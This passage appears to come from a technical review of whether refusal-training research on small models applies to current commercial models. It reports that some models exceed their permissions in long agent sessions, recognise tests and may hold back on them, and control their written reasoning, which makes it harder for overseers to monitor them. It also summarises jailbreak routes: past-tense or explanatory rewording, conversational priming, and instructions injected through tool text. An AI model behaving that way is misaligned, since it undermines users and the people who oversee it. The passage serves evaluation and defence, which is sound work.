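This difference matters for likelihood displacement, in which DPO can move probability from refusals to harmful answers that appear in no training pair. A model that writes its own answers during training will eventually produce some of these harmful answers, and a low reward can then make them less likely. This correction works only on the kinds of request used in training, so it doesn't guarantee a refusal when the question about the neighbour's lock is asked in another form.

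The findings on DPO still apply to models trained with it. Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, has a DPO stage between SFT and reinforcement learning. OpenAI describes its safety training only in outline, so outsiders cannot tell whether its current models have a similar stage.

### Models with nine billion parameters or fewer

A method that does best on a small model may not do best on a larger one. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 chat models of four sizes on school maths problems, using the same code with different loss functions. The table shows the percentage of test problems that models of two sizes solved. IPO, KTO and SimPO are related to DPO, and SimPO needs no reference model.

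| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.16 | 75.82 |
| SFT | 54.36 | 76.42 |
| IPO | 52.24 | 81.35 |
| KTO | 51.15 | 80.21 |
| DPO | 49.08 | 83.85 |
| SimPO | 38.67 | 85.82 |

The ranking almost reversed, with SimPO moving from last to first and SFT from first to last. Training updated only a small add-on in the larger models but all the weights in the smaller ones. In a check at three billion parameters, this made little difference.

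Much of the reversal may be due to answer formatting. The scores in the table count an answer only if it has the expected format. Li reports that a more flexible rule would raise SFT's score at seven billion parameters by 3.9 points and lower SimPO's by 4.9, leaving them almost level at about 80.3% and 80.9%. A comparison of refusal methods could reverse similarly if one method produced refusals that the judge recognised more easily.

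The study measured maths and general ability, not refusal, so it doesn't show that rankings of refusal methods reverse too. But it is a reason not to assume that ORPO will beat SFT on a large model just because it did on three small ones. At 1.5 billion parameters, the methods' scores also differed by 19.3 points on the training task but by only about half a point on harder maths and on general tests. A method's lead in refusing familiar requests might shrink just as much on reworded or unfamiliar ones.

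Small differences in results between loss functions need particularly careful checking. Li compared 19 variants with plain DPO on models with 1.5 billion parameters, training each five times, and found none significantly better after correcting for the number of comparisons. Li also found a software error that had made runs with different random seeds identical. A trainer who sees no variation between seeds should check for the same error before trusting the result.

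Larger models aren't always safer. In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol kept 85.6% of its messages within policy, compared with 94.7% for the smaller Terra and 90.5% for Luna. The mechanisms found in small models may exist in large ones, but the size of their effects and the ranking of methods in large models are unknown. This caution applies most to results from the three-million-parameter model that Jain and colleagues trained at two learning rates.

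### A fixed refusal sentence as the target

Several experiments trained models to give one stock refusal, such as the one-line apology used to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful past-tense requests it had previously answered. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has instead trained its models to give what it calls safe completions, which help as much as its policies allow.

OpenAI's main measure is the share of responses and actions that its policies don't forbid. A score of 99.8% means that almost every response was safe, but not that the model refused 99.8% of the requests. It can't be compared directly with a refusal rate from a study that detected refusals by looking for apologies. Over-refusal is also harder to measure, because a model can answer a harmless question but add too many warnings. OpenAI includes excessive or judgemental caveats in its assessment of over-refusal.

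The finding that models learn a stock sentence within about 100 training steps still applies to anyone who trains a model on one. But it is weak evidence of how quickly a model learns to separate the safe part of an answer from the harmful part.

### When a request for an explanation removes the refusal

Models that refuse to provide usable material will often explain the same topic. Jordan turned 265 requests into requests for explanations, and 263 of these were never refused in four tries each.

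Chance can explain only a small part of this result. Jordan had chosen requests that the models already answered sometimes. If a model refused such a request half the time, it would answer four times in a row in about 6% of cases, or roughly 17 of the 265. The change in what the request asked for must have caused most of the rest.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the explanations contain. An explanation of why some locks are weak need not include instructions for opening one, so a model that gives the explanation but refuses the instructions is behaving correctly. If the explanation includes every step, the model has given the instructions in another form and the refusal has failed. The original refusal may also have been the mistake, because the requests came from collections of harmless and controversial prompts.

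Jordan's judges recorded whether the models complied, but not whether their explanations contained anything dangerous. The result is therefore good evidence that the kind of help requested affects refusals, but weak evidence of a safety failure. A tester can find out whether the explanations are dangerous by comparing each one with the note of harmful content written for the original request.

The same check would help with past-tense requests, which can also become requests for an explanation. Current models may be right to answer many of these, so a high compliance rate alone wouldn't distinguish them from the 2024 models that gave harmful instructions.

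### No reasoning before the answer

Most of the fine-tuned models answered without reasoning first. OpenAI trains its current models to reason before they answer, and says this helps them follow its policies and resist attempts to get around them. It introduced the approach in 2024 as deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of safety policies and works out how they apply to a request before it answers.

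The reasoning methods tested on small models, particularly training from written guidelines, resemble this approach more closely than plain refusal training does. They probably lower attack success rates in current models too, since reasoning gives a model a chance to recognise harm that the wording hides. The exact rates measured on small models don't carry over, because current models differ in size, data and training.

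A model's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to why a refusal failed. OpenAI tested whether models could control their written reasoning when told to, for example by alternating capital and small letters while solving a problem. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words) long, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning.

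Outside testers may not be able to see a model's reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read Astra's reasoning but not GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Single-turn text without tools

An earlier message can change whether a model refuses the same request. Jordan wrote 60 questions, each asking for a critical opinion about a type of real institution, and put them to nine models in three ways. The table shows the percentage of the time that three of the models complied. The larger request asked for a ranking of every institution of that type, presented as objective fact and with insults for anyone who disagreed.

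| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 10.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8 | 41.0 | 43.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Opus 5 complied more than twice as often after refusing the larger request, while Gemini almost stopped complying. A harmless first question made all nine models more likely to refuse. A model's refusal rate in a conversation can therefore be much higher or lower than its single-turn rate. The experiment doesn't reveal a general way past refusals, because the questions were not dangerous and the larger request didn't significantly increase any model's compliance on refused prompts from public benchmarks.

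Developers now run their own tests over several turns. In OpenAI's simulated conversations about mental health, the share of messages within policy rose from 82.0% for GPT-5.5 to 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In those about self-harm, it fell slightly, from 86.8% to 85.6%. OpenAI also uses automated attackers that adapt to each answer, and the model fails if any attempt gets harmful help. GPT-6 Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

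Tools let a model act as well as answer. A model could decline to explain how to commit fraud and still fill in the form that commits it, so OpenAI grades the actions as well as the final message. Tools also bring in text that the user didn't write. When the security company Gray Swan tested harmful instructions hidden in such text, they succeeded at least once in 15 attempts in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios with Astra and 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the preference or unlearning experiments tested this.

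Long sessions may also weaken refusals. OpenAI gave a persistent agent built on Astra a series of related tasks with changing permissions. With five tasks between the first and the last, the agent moderately exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of runs, and with ten it did so in 19.7%. Exceeding permissions is different from answering a harmful request, so this result is only a reason to test refusals late in a session as well as at the start.

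### A model without input and output filters

Like most researchers, OpenAI runs its main safety and jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the product's filters. Published findings about unfiltered models are therefore relevant to those scores, but not to what users can get from the finished product.

The product also has safeguards beyond the model's trained refusals. OpenAI runs classifiers on the internal activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, which can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. Other systems scan some conversations and look for patterns across several conversations. In one test of the GPT-6 Astra safeguards, the monitor blocked between 85% and 87.5% of high-risk cybersecurity activity, depending on the product.

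These rates can't just be multiplied. If the model refused 91.5% of harmful requests and a filter blocked 85% of the rest, about 1.3% would get through, but this assumes that the two layers fail independently on the same set of requests. That assumption failed for OpenAI's o1 models in 2024, when past-tense wording weakened both the models' refusals and the filter in front of them. A tester needs to send the same reworded or unfamiliar requests through the whole system and record which layer stopped each one.

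What a model refuses can also depend on the user. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk, and approved security researchers get fewer refusals. Results from one account therefore may not apply to other users.

### Tests that the developer has not trained on

A researcher who fine-tunes an open model usually knows what safety data they added. But an outsider testing a commercial model can't rule out that the developer trained on a public test, such as the 2024 one that rewords requests in the past tense.

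In OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, half the prompts come from an attacker model that wrote none of the training data. This is similar to testing on a type of distribution shift that was excluded from training, so results on that half are better evidence of generalisation than results on the other half.

Comparisons with older models on this set are less informative. The attackers wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models, so those models were bound to do badly. OpenAI acknowledges this. It may also explain part of the gap between Astra's 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% on cybersecurity jailbreaks, if OpenAI collected those prompts in the same way.

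The attackers that adapt over several turns give a fairer comparison because they adjust to whichever model they face. OpenAI kept them out of Astra's training too, and describes them as quite different from the ones used in training. Astra's improvement on this test is the best evidence here that a current model's refusals can generalise to new attacks, but it doesn't show whether they generalise to ordinary rewording, such as a polite question in Latvian.

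### Behaviour in tests and in use

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research used more artificial scenarios and found such awareness in 50.6% of samples at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness.

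thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse on some biology tests because it recognised them and held back. That is one possible reading of mixed results. With refusals, the concern is that a model might refuse more reliably in a test than in use.

These measurements come from tests of coding and deception, so they don't show whether awareness changes refusals. In OpenAI's coding tests, awareness may not fully explain why Astra received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still received about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out tasks on which either model showed awareness. But this could have missed awareness that a model didn't write in its reasoning, and Astra is unusually good at controlling what it writes.

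Real conversations are a better source of prompts than the list of direct requests in a typical refusal benchmark, which is easy to recognise as a test. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past conversations with GPT-5.5 and replaced the last answer with one written by the new model. An automated judge then checked the new answers for forbidden content. From the results, OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers would break its harassment policy.

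To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with real traffic. The simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2, though errors tended to be larger for rarer kinds of content. The simulation used only text conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. It can't show how users would respond to the new model's refusals, for example by rewording the request. Unlike a benchmark, it estimates how often harmful answers occur in ordinary use. However, harmful answers to a rare kind of rewording would hardly affect that estimate.

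The table gives the status of each assumption and a test that a reader can run.

| Assumption | Status in late 2026 | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| Offline training on fixed pairs | Findings apply to models with a DPO stage. Unknown for reinforcement learning. | Compare freely written answers to shifted requests before and after each training stage |
| Nine billion parameters or fewer | Mechanisms may carry over. Effect sizes and rankings of methods are unknown. | Compare the methods again on the intended model, with several seeds |
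| A fixed refusal sentence | Fails for models trained to give safe completions | Grade what each answer provides, including explanations, and count needless caveats on harmless requests |
| No reasoning before the answer | Fails for leading models. The benefit of reasoning probably carries over. | Run past-tense, translated and persuasive requests at each reasoning setting |
| Single-turn text without tools | Fails as a description of use. Single-turn rates don't predict rates in conversation. | Put the same request first, after a harmless exchange and after a refusal, and grade any actions |
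| No input or output filters | Holds for most published model scores, but not for products | Test the model alone and the whole system, and record which layer stopped each request |
| Tests the developer has not trained on | Unknown for public tests. Held-out attackers give better evidence. | Write new requests, hold out whole kinds of shift, and keep both private until the final run |
| Behaviour in tests equal to behaviour in use | Doubtful in general and unmeasured for refusals | Place the same requests in realistic conversations and compare the refusal rates with those on a plain list |
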